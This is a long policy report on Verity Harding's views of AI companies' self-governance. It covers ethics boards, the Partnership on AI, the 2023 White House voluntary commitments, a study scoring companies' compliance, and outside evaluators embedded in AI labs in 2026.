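# Verity Harding on voluntary commitments and self-governance by AI companies

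## Who Verity Harding is and what self-governance means

Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist who directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. In 2016 she became the first global head of public policy at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) argues that society at large, and not only the people building AI, should decide what the technology is for. That argument bears directly on self-governance, in which a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces the rules for its own conduct. AI companies have relied heavily on self-governance, often through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Harding has unusual firsthand knowledge of the subject because she helped set up some of the industry's self-governance.

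### From Westminster to DeepMind

Harding studied history, then advised Nick Clegg while he was Britain's Deputy Prime Minister. In *Who's responsible for AI?*, an interview written up by Marshall (2024) for the software company 1Password, she recalls working on a bitterly controversial bill to update the security services' powers for the digital age. She was struck by how little the politicians responsible for regulating technology knew about it, and how few people could speak the language of both politics and technology.

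She advised Clegg until 2013, according to Pembroke College, Oxford, in *Why AI Needs You*, and then joined Google. Between the two jobs, Edward Snowden, a US intelligence contractor, leaked documents on government surveillance, making an already fraught subject more so. As Google's head of security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, she handled online extremism and encryption, and spent much of her time explaining privacy and security to politicians. So before she started working on AI, she had worked for a government writing rules and then for a company that would have to follow them.

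Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, offered Harding the policy job from a car on his way to catch a flight to South Korea, where DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo was about to make headlines. She had expected a quieter life because, as she remembers it, nobody was talking about AI. DeepMind and its peers began setting up ethics institutions when few politicians were asking them to.

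Harding co-founded DeepMind's research and ethics unit in 2017, according to ai@cam, Cambridge's university-wide AI programme. She also co-founded the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies together with civil society groups and academics, and later served as its treasurer. In 2018 and 2019 she sat on the expert network that drew up AI principles for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These were the first AI principles agreed between governments.

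Biographies differ a little on when she left. The Washington Speakers Bureau, in *Verity Harding*, dates her time as head of policy to 2016–2021, while ai@cam says she spent a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A secondment probably explains the difference. Jesus College, Cambridge, says in its profile *Verity Harding* that she researched the history of technology governance at the university while still employed by DeepMind. Alongside the Cambridge project, she now runs a consultancy, Formation Advisory, whose clients she describes on her website as "the world's leading companies and public leaders".

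This career gives her first-hand knowledge that most critics of the industry lack, but it also gives her reasons to be gentle with the industry. She founded some of the institutions in question, advises large companies for a living, and calls Hassabis a "visionary and inspirational scientist". Princeton University Press records that Clegg, her former boss, was president of global affairs at Meta when he endorsed her book, and Meta is one of the companies whose promises are at issue. None of this makes her wrong, but her criticisms of the industry deserve somewhat more weight than her compliments, because criticizing it runs against her interests.

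### AI as a political question

Harding starts from the claim that all technology is political. She argues that inventions come out of particular societies, and that politics and culture determine whose work gets funded and how people receive and regulate the results. *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* applies this to AI with an example from Harding's own preferences. She is comfortable with an AI recommending a television programme but much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. In her view, where to draw that line depends on what people value, and knowing how a neural network works gives nobody a better claim to decide. She therefore thinks that society, and not only AI's builders, should decide how AI is used. "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone," she told *TIME* magazine in September 2023, in a remark quoted by Pembroke College.

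Harding's thesis is about who has standing to decide, and it doesn't predict that companies will break their word. If a company made ten promises about its AI and kept them all, something would still be missing on her reasoning, because nobody outside the company would have had a say in which promises it made. This is an inference from her argument, but others have stated the same conclusion outright. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Fathom, an organisation that works on AI policy, argues that if government leaves regulation to industry alone, private companies choose values for everybody else. Fathom calls this a "democratic deficit".

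Fathom also points out that companies have technical knowledge that governments lack and can move faster, so any workable system needs them. Harding's own story from Westminster, about legislators who did not understand what they were legislating on, supports this. She replies that citizens can learn enough to hold a view without becoming research scientists, and that more people should learn to work in both technology and government. This is persuasive for questions like whether a hospital should use an AI to triage patients. It is less obviously enough for deciding whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is safe to release. Voters can say how much risk is acceptable, but somebody still has to measure the risk, and the company that built the model holds much of the relevant evidence.

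Two of her other opinions affect what she would want from rules for AI. She finds talk of AI causing human extinction "very unhelpful", and at DeepMind she wanted to move the conversation from the Terminator to bias, accountability, security and safety. A reader who puts extinction first will want different things from a company's rules than she does. She also objects to describing AI development as an arms race between the United States and China that one side must win. In *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, a conversation with the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy BCG, she warned that in an arms race "anything goes in pursuit of winning". If she is right, this framing threatens voluntary restraint in particular, because it gives companies a patriotic reason to drop any promise that slows them down.

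### What she has written, and when

Harding told 1Password that she had finished *AI Needs You*, or very nearly, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. She changed little afterwards. The book already had a good deal about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and she added material on ChatGPT mainly because it saved her from explaining the idea from scratch. On 21 July 2023, seven companies made the White House commitments, a set of promises on AI safety, security and trust. The book came out in March 2024, but the core of its argument predates these commitments, the industry's most prominent pledge, and is not a response to them.

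*AI Needs You* is also mainly a work of history. Perlego's contents list shows four historical chapters between an opening and a conclusion: one on the space race, one on IVF and the British commission that examined it, and two on the internet, before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One reviewer, whose piece Nordot republished, complained that scene-setting takes up most of the book before it reaches the present. Other reviewers liked the history a great deal. Harding uses the book to show that democracies have steered powerful technologies before, rather than to audit what AI companies have promised.

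The paperback, with a new preface, came out on 2 September 2025, according to the bookseller Unity Books. The White House commitments were by then more than two years old, so the preface is the only part of the book she wrote after companies had built up a substantial record under them. Harding also writes a Substack newsletter on AI, politics and culture under the same title, *AI Needs You*.

Her interviews are the best guide to how she has talked about governance since the commitments. In ai@cam's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), an interview from a little over three months after the White House announcement, she talked about human rights, autonomous weapons and governments making better use of existing institutions. The commitments did not come up there or in the 1Password interview of April 2024. Neither interviewer asked about them, so her silence is not evidence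 of approval or contempt.

Her broadcast conversations cover similar ground. In 2024 she joined a panel on state regulation, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Can governments regulate AI without stifling innovation?* Late that year she discussed the oversight of AI, and the distance between the technology industry and government, on the Life With Machines podcast episode *Why AI Is NOT The Manhattan Project*. The BCG conversation comes closest to the conduct of companies, with a segment on what business leaders can do to shape AI governance, but that is still a broader subject than whether to trust a company to keep a voluntary promise. Together, the two written interviews make clear who she thinks should decide about AI, but they give no verdict on the White House commitments, so any verdict has to come from applying her general argument.

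### Three forms of self-governance

People use "self-governance" for arrangements that have little in common except that no law requires them. Three kinds matter most in AI, and Harding helped set up examples of two.

An ethics body is a board, council, review panel or research unit that a company sets up to examine the ethics of its own work. DeepMind's research and ethics unit is an example. Such a body can examine research closely while there is still time to change it, which outsiders rarely can. But it depends on the company, which normally provides its budget, remit and access to information.

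In a multistakeholder body, companies share decisions with civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments. The Partnership on AI is the example Harding knows best, and she describes it as independent. Including people from outside the industry partly meets her demand for wider participation, though including campaign groups or professors is not the same as giving the public a say. Membership is also voluntary, so a body that needs companies to join has a reason not to ask too much of them.

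A public pledge needs no organisation. A company announces what it will do and leaves others to hold it to its word. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did this at the White House in July 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The government played a considerable part. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as something companies could do at once while the administration worked on regulation. Such a pledge is still self-governance, because each company was free to refuse and carries out the promise itself, but it is much less private than a code of conduct on a corporate website.

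### Four questions to ask of any rule

Labels such as "independent", "binding" or "industry-led" are a poor guide to how much a rule constrains anyone. It is more useful to ask who writes the rule, who checks whether companies comply, what happens when one does not, and who can withdraw the rule. Harding does not use this list, but this report uses it to compare arrangements that she and others discuss separately. These include statutory rules, which are set by a legislature or a regulator it empowers and carry legal penalties for breach. The typical answers follow, though individual cases vary.

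| | Who writes it | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics body | The company | The company's staff or appointees | Whatever management decides | The company |
| Multistakeholder body | The members together | The members, if they agree to | Criticism, or at most expulsion | The members; any one of them can also leave |
| Public pledge | The company, sometimes with a government | Whoever takes an interest | Mostly bad publicity | The company |
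| Statutory rule | A legislature or regulator | A regulator and the courts | Legal penalties | A legislature, regulator or court |

For the White House commitments, "whoever takes an interest" in the table included a group of researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring scheme for the eight promises and applied it to 16 companies, using what the companies had disclosed publicly. An outside checker in that position can establish that a company has published no evidence of keeping a promise, but often cannot tell whether the company kept it. A regulator with the power to demand documents does not have this problem.

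Harding's thesis mainly concerns the first question, who writes the rules. If decisions about AI belong to society, a code that an industry drafts alone falls short however strictly the industry enforces it. The other three questions are about whether a rule holds under pressure, and the evidence for that has to come from what companies have done. A rule can do well on one count and badly on the other, as when a legislature passes an AI law after wide public debate but gives the regulator no staff.

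The distinction matters now because the industry is proposing stronger forms of self-governance. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports growing support for a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an idea from Hassabis, who hired Harding. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must by law belong to it, so they cannot leave and carry on trading. It inspects them and can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it and approves most of its rules. An AI body that closely copied this model would be, in its checking, penalties and limits on withdrawal, much nearer to a statutory rule than to a pledge.

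Companies may not want all of that. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for safety standards that grow out of industry practice, alongside government oversight, according to Borak (2026) in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. The companies said this could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". "Alongside" could mean that the government approves each rule or that it only receives a copy. That difference would matter to Harding's argument because it determines whether anyone outside the industry can reject a rule.

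## Ethics bodies inside and around AI companies

Before selling DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million, its founders tried to settle who could overrule Google. They wanted an ethics and safety board, and Google agreed to one when it bought the company. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, names another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google on this. Harding joined DeepMind two years after the sale and had no part in the deal.

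DeepMind's ethics board was powerful on paper. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's profile for The Economist's *1843* magazine, examined who controlled the laboratory. According to 9to5Google's summary, the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that stopped Google from taking DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. An ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning a hypothetical system able to do most of what a human mind can do. This account of the contract rests on one unnamed person familiar with the sale, and giving up control of a system that doesn't exist is a small concession. An early news report described a wider job for the board, devising rules for how Google could and could not use DeepMind's technology, which would have been a larger concession.

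The board could have done all of this in private, but outsiders had no way to tell and no reason to assume that it did. The public learned of the board from a leak to the news site The Information. Three years after the sale, according to a Guardian article that a blog reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018), DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. Meanwhile, senior staff cited the board as one way DeepMind was leading on ethics. By 2024, two internal committees did the visible work at Google DeepMind, one that recommends whether a model should go ahead and one for extreme risks from AGI.

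### Reviewers, researchers and a council that lasted a week

DeepMind was more open about its health business, which worked with British hospitals and their patients' records. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outsiders to examine that work, and the panel published annual reports. The reviewers could criticise DeepMind in public but could not overrule it. In late 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended with the move. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the panel among the failed experiments in governing AI. The panel was short-lived, but that judgment is a little harsh on its reports, which included public criticism of DeepMind. Harding has no known connection with the panel.

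Harding built a research unit at DeepMind called Ethics & Society, which launched in October 2017 to study the effects of new technologies on society. She led it with a colleague, Sean Legassick, and the two announced it in a blog post. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) quotes the post as accepting "a responsibility to conduct and support open research" into the wider implications of DeepMind's work. The promise of openness set the unit apart from the 2014 board. But its staff worked for DeepMind, and their job was research. Their papers might persuade colleagues, but nothing in the launch announcement gave the unit the power to delay a project.

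Google tried outsiders again in 2019 with its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which could only advise. Its members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google employees petitioned against the appointments, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced his resignation on Twitter. Google closed the council a week after announcing it. Harding was at DeepMind at the time and had no known role in this council either.

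Google's council was far more public than DeepMind's board, and that publicity led to its end, because people can only object to advisers whose names they know. The employees who signed the petitions influenced Google more that week than the council ever did.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, which Harding also helped to found, was meant to be less dependent on any one company. Large technology firms set it up in September 2016. VentureBeat (2020) reported that by October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. Its members included Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. From 2018 Harding co-chaired its working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI with Ed Felten, a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House.

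The Partnership could bring its members together, publish guidance and take positions, but it could not give them orders. It took more than two years to reach specific policy questions. It then opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, which was a real position, though it probably required little sacrifice from its biggest members. It published its list of members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a given policy paper, so readers could not tell how much the companies had shaped it.

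In October 2020 the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year as a member. One of the two main reasons given in its letter was that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. This is a complaint about the Partnership's lack of power over its members, based on first-hand but brief experience.

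The letter also described a disagreement about policy. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it concluded that the Partnership's work was incompatible with this. Amazon and Microsoft both sold facial recognition, so a body that worked by consensus was never likely to call for a ban, even if every member company listened to campaigners. Access Now had already written when it joined that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards behind them.

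Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also believed that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled these issues internally. She would not name the organisations that had taken part, so her claim could not be checked.

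In June of that year, during the largest protests in American history, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to US police forces. The Partnership had produced an educational resource on the subject but taken no position. As with Google's council, pressure from people outside any ethics body seems to have had more effect than the body itself.

### Harding on the companies

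Harding has said little publicly about these institutions. Perlego's table of contents for *AI Needs You* shows no chapter about them. In the 1Password interview that Marshall wrote up, Harding mentions DeepMind's ethics teams and the Partnership as part of her career but doesn't say whether they were effective.

Harding is much franker about the industry than about the ethics bodies meant to restrain it. "No doubt Silicon Valley has a culture problem," she writes in the book. "Trust is waning. Greed is winning." *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology and international law, reports her view, based on her own experience, that the industry is short of compromise, humility and "acceptance that your world view might not be correct". In the 1Password interview she said that the technology industry likes to think everything it does is happening for the first time.

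The remark about world views is more interesting for ethics bodies. Much of an ethics adviser's job is telling clever, successful people that they may be wrong. If those people can't take that possibility seriously, the advice will fail even when no money is at stake, and giving the advisers more pay or a grander title will not help. Greed is a different problem, because a greedy executive may understand the advice.

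In *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, a WIRED interview (Khalili, 2026), Harding said that the speed and volume of investment had affected the industry but could not by themselves explain its turn from cooperation to rivalry. She thought the major laboratories were complicit in arms-race talk, which she said "accrues power to them" because it presents AI as so powerful and so new that only they can be trusted with it. Her point can be extended to company ethics boards, although she did not do so herself. A board can feed the same impression if it persuades politicians that the right people are already dealing with the problem.

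Harding's years inside Alphabet leave her well placed to describe how its managers take criticism, but in these interviews she gives judgments without examples. She doesn't describe a project that went ahead over her unit's objections, or one that the unit stopped. Either example would be more useful than remarks about humility, and few other people could provide one.

Her present work may have something to do with this, since she advises chief executives on AI strategy and criticizing "Silicon Valley" in general doesn't offend any particular client. One reviewer thought she was careful in her book not to upset the industry. Her claim that technologists ignore history also helps promote her history book, which is a smaller problem. Her testimony is good evidence that a senior insider found the culture resistant to challenge, but it is weak evidence of what any one ethics body achieved.

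### Why an ethics body may not bind a company

Her remarks supply part of an argument that ethics bodies cannot be relied on:

1. The company chooses who sits on the body.
2. The company controls what the body gets to know.
3. The company can ignore the body or close it.
4. When following the advice would cost a great deal of money, the company will usually keep the money.

If all four premises are true, the body cannot hold the company to any expensive commitment. Only the fourth is recognisably Harding's, and it is a little stronger than what she wrote, since greed can be winning without prevailing in every case. The other three describe how companies have set these bodies up. The conclusion is an inference that Harding might well dispute, since she helped found two of the institutions it covers.

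Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research team on ethical AI, both lost their jobs in the winter of 2020–21, after a dispute over a critical paper and complaints about diversity. (Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.) Twitter dismissed several members of its ethical AI team in 2022, effectively shutting the team down. Companies ignore ethics staff and advisers more often than they sack them, but this is harder to see from outside. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years, and in 2022 it announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned.

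The fourth premise is harder to prove, because companies rarely announce that they have chosen profit over advice. But competition has clearly changed how cautious they are willing to be. After ChatGPT came out, Google reportedly decided to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Hassabis, whose company had fought for an ethics board nine years earlier, told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn", according to *Book review*. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradual release crumbled once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. None of this shows that anybody overruled an ethics body, but it does suggest that good arguments alone would not have been enough for such a body to secure a long delay in early 2023.

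### Whether better design would help

Specialists in corporate governance reply that most of these failures come from how companies designed the bodies. A company doesn't have to pick every member, and it can sign away its power to ignore the body's conclusions. On this view, Google's council shows that appointments need to be made carefully, but it is little evidence of whether a well-designed council would work.

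Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, shows that the design of such a body can make a large difference. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. A committee of the board proposes new members, who serve three-year terms. Meta has also agreed by contract to follow the board's decisions on content. These arrangements address much of the first and third premises. But the contract offers limited protection, because a court will typically order a company that breaks one to pay compensation rather than keep its promise.

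Company law can give an oversight body more power over management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares with the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it so that the trust would eventually choose a majority. Trustees who choose a majority do not have to persuade management, because they can replace the directors who appoint it. However, under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

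The hardest problem to fix in an ethics body is its access to information. Members who work for the company know what is going on but can lose their jobs. Outside members are safer, but they depend on what the company shows them. Members also need time, and Axon's board had two official meetings a year. Even with a binding vote, a poorly informed body will mostly approve the company's decisions because it won't know which ones to oppose.

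So better design can weaken three of the four premises and make the fourth matter less by taking some expensive decisions away from management. But the company still chooses whether to have such a body at all. The people who recommend strong ethics boards expect few companies to want one, because it would reduce a company's power. The companies that most need restraining are presumably the least likely to volunteer. Even a perfectly designed trust wouldn't answer Harding's main objection, because a handful of expert trustees is not the public. Anthropic chose its first trustees for their understanding of AI and its effects on society. That is a sensible qualification, but it gives no one outside the company a say in who they are.

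### The evaluators of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 two leading companies gave outside evaluators access on much better terms than DeepMind's board is known to have had. On 15 October Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

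OpenAI followed in mid-November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms directly address the second premise. It is hard for a company to use an evaluator just for show when that evaluator works inside the company and can publish without its approval. Much will depend on how the companies use the powers they have kept. They could reasonably redact the details of a security flaw, but hiding how serious it is would defeat the purpose of the report. Delays matter too, because a warning published after a model's release can no longer affect the decision to release it. OpenAI's agreed scopes could be the biggest limit, because they may prevent an assessor from examining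 what turns out to matter.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. The rights both companies announced are to look and to publish, so the company still decides whether to release a model. Harding gave her WIRED interview months before either announcement and is not known to have commented on them. On her reasoning, the published reports would be the valuable part, because people outside the industry could base arguments on them.

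## Voluntary pledges and the 2023 White House commitments

An ethics body or a visiting evaluator deals with one company at a time. With the White House commitments, every signatory made much the same promises, in a text that anyone could read and quote back at it. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven original companies promised to:

1. attack their own models on purpose to find dangerous failings, which is known as red-teaming, and bring in outside experts to help;
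2. work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. invest in security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people tell when AI has produced a sound or an image, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they should be used for;
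7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are firmer than others. The red-teaming commitment lists dangers to test for, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The commitment on information sharing is much softer, because a company can "work toward" sharing for years without achieving it.

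Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. Apple followed on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). That brought the total to sixteen companies. Several of them mainly sell chips, business software or data services and do not compete to build the most capable models.

The companies also limited which models their promises covered. In July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind its rivals could therefore release its best model yet without being bound by those commitments, if the model fell short of GPT-4. The September signatories agreed to a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which closed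 this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own previous best. But the revision also required companies to give the listed dangers significant attention only "where relevant" to the model, and it loosened the commitment to share information by requiring that sharing respect their contracts.

All of the companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Neither text names anyone to decide when that has happened, and the companies can abandon an intention more easily than an obligation. The White House called the July promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises had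 to lead to binding rules. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the commitments. The promises belonged to the companies, so they did not lapse when Biden left office.

### Applying Harding's argument

Harding did not discuss the White House commitments in her main interviews after July 2023, or in her WIRED conversation with Khalili. That conversation was mostly about the arms-race framing and geopolitics, with a few questions about the AI companies near the end. The rest of this section therefore applies her general argument to the commitments, and she might apply it differently.

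Judged by who writes the rules, the commitments are better than a code that a company drafts alone. An elected administration obtained them and, according to the White House, consulted twenty other governments while developing them. That July, Vice President Kamala Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss the risks of AI. But discussing risks with these leaders gave them less say than letting them amend the text would have, and no legislature voted on it.

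Most of the promises are about building AI safely. They barely address what companies should build it for, the question Harding most wants society to answer. The eighth promise comes closest to answering it, but lets companies choose which of society's problems to work on.

### The promise to protect model weights

The third promise, to protect model weights, is a good test of how such a pledge works because a failure would be serious. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't undo the theft.

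The companies promised in writing to give access to the weights only to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The text sets no outside standard for any of this. Insider protection must be consistent with what a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that is careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still comply.

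The promise also covers only unreleased weights. It does not stop a company from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Harding considers this a serious omission. Engineers know best how to secure a server, but whether to make powerful models available to everybody is a political choice that the signatories kept for themselves.

Nobody was responsible for checking compliance. Companies did not have to report on their security to the public or to an inspector, so outsiders had to work from whatever the companies chose to publish.

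The text also sets no penalty for a breach. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive customers, which might cover a flagrant lie about security, but it would be hard to build a case on a phrase as loose as "appropriately secure". The main deterrent is commercial, since a company whose weights are stolen loses an expensive asset. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to keep this promise than most of the others. That reason is still weaker than the public would want, because the company does not bear most of the harm if a thief uses the model to attack a hospital.

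Any signatory could drop the promise at any time without anyone's permission. If it changed its practice without announcing it, outsiders might not find out.

### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of one of the eight commitments. They counted only evidence the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

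The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple came bottom with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70%. The averages for the separate promises varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
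| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weight security has the lowest average score in the study, at either 17% or 22.9%. The text gives Palantir zero, which produces the lower figure, while the detailed scores give it full marks. The lower figure is probably the intended one, since the text also states that no company earned full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme.

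A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The scoring could also be strict. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights. Even so, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies could evidently disclose something without showing attackers how to get past their defences.

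Secrecy is a much poorer excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them so that they send in reports. Yet half of the companies scored zero. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward scheme as evidence of compliance but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

The high score for watermarking, by contrast, is inflated. Companies that did not make audio or images, including Anthropic, received full marks by default. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any promise. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when other conduct pointed the other way. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% score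 measures how much the companies could demonstrate. Their actual conduct may have been better or worse, because the scoring rules were sometimes harsh and sometimes generous.

The scores for individual commitments are more informative than the average. All sixteen companies published something about what their models could do, which also served as advertising. Only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies seem to have done most where a promise matched their commercial interests, though some of the sixteen had less to evaluate than others.

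As part of the eighth commitment, companies promised to help citizens understand AI's nature, limits and effects, but none of the sixteen earned the point for doing so. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a set of principles for an AI system, but the researchers gave no credit for this because it didn't improve the public's understanding. That seems a fair reading of the promise. On Harding's reasoning, though, the exercise was worth more than most educational campaigns because it gave people outside the company some influence over what the company built.

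The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the promises better. A company that already ran red-team exercises could sign and carry on as before. Separating the effect of the pledge from what companies would have done anyway would require a record of their practices before they signed. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each promise.

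### Why competition strains a pledge

A company can lose time or customers by keeping a promise, and the benefit often goes to everybody, including rivals that showed no restraint. Each company might be willing to test its models for another month if the others did the same, but a pledge gives it little assurance that they will, particularly when outsiders can't verify most of the conduct it covers.

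A company can drop a voluntary pledge, as Google did with its principles on weapons and surveillance, which were separate from the White House commitments. Google published them in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves much more to its own judgment than a ban on weapons did.

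The old pledge had some value during the more than six years it lasted. It gave employees and journalists a clear standard to hold Google to, and the company had to withdraw it in public. But Google abandoned it when its view of its competitors and of the world changed, which is when a voluntary commitment is supposed to restrain a company. Google gave competition as its reason, but it may also have wanted lucrative defence contracts, and executives prefer to talk about democracy rather than revenue.

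Harding's account of the arms-race idea fits this episode, although she and Khalili did not discuss Google's decision. She traced the idea to two groups. One sincerely believed that AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands and that democracies should therefore control it, which is close to what Hassabis and Manyika wrote. The other opposed regulation and found China a useful bogeyman, arguing, "If you regulate us, you let China win." A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who quotes Harding on AI as a "geopolitical battlefield", calls this framing a convenient pretext for developing AI without restraint. Harding is fairer to the people she disagrees with, because she accepts that some of them are sincere.

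Her claim that such talk "accrues power" to the laboratories also helps explain why a company can break a pledge with little consequence. A company that drops a safety promise ordinarily looks greedy, but it can look patriotic if the public believes that the country is in a race it must win. Bad publicity, the main penalty for breaking a pledge, then loses much of its force.

The framing makes agreements among American companies look inadequate as well, because a Chinese rival could ignore them. No Chinese company signed the White House commitments, but the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That makes it harder to argue that Chinese companies would never join such an agreement, though it doesn't prove that Zhipu kept its promises.

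Harding told Khalili she thought it was possible to have both competition and safety, but that the language of a race helped nobody to plan calmly. This is a weaker claim than the economic argument, and perhaps too weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers even if every politician stopped talking about an arms race.

### The case for voluntary commitments

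Defenders of voluntary commitments point first to speed. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that the government and industry could create and refine such promises much faster than laws. The White House commitments show that they can at least be created quickly. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, and seven companies had signed by late July, sooner than most legislatures could have passed a law on red-teaming.

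Voluntary commitments are easy to revise, but someone has to be responsible for revising them, and the record on this is mixed. Within two months, the administration improved the definition of which models were covered, which is impressive. But when Apple signed in July 2024, it made essentially the same promises as the other companies had in 2023, and nobody had yet specified how much red-teaming was enough or what it meant to "protect children".

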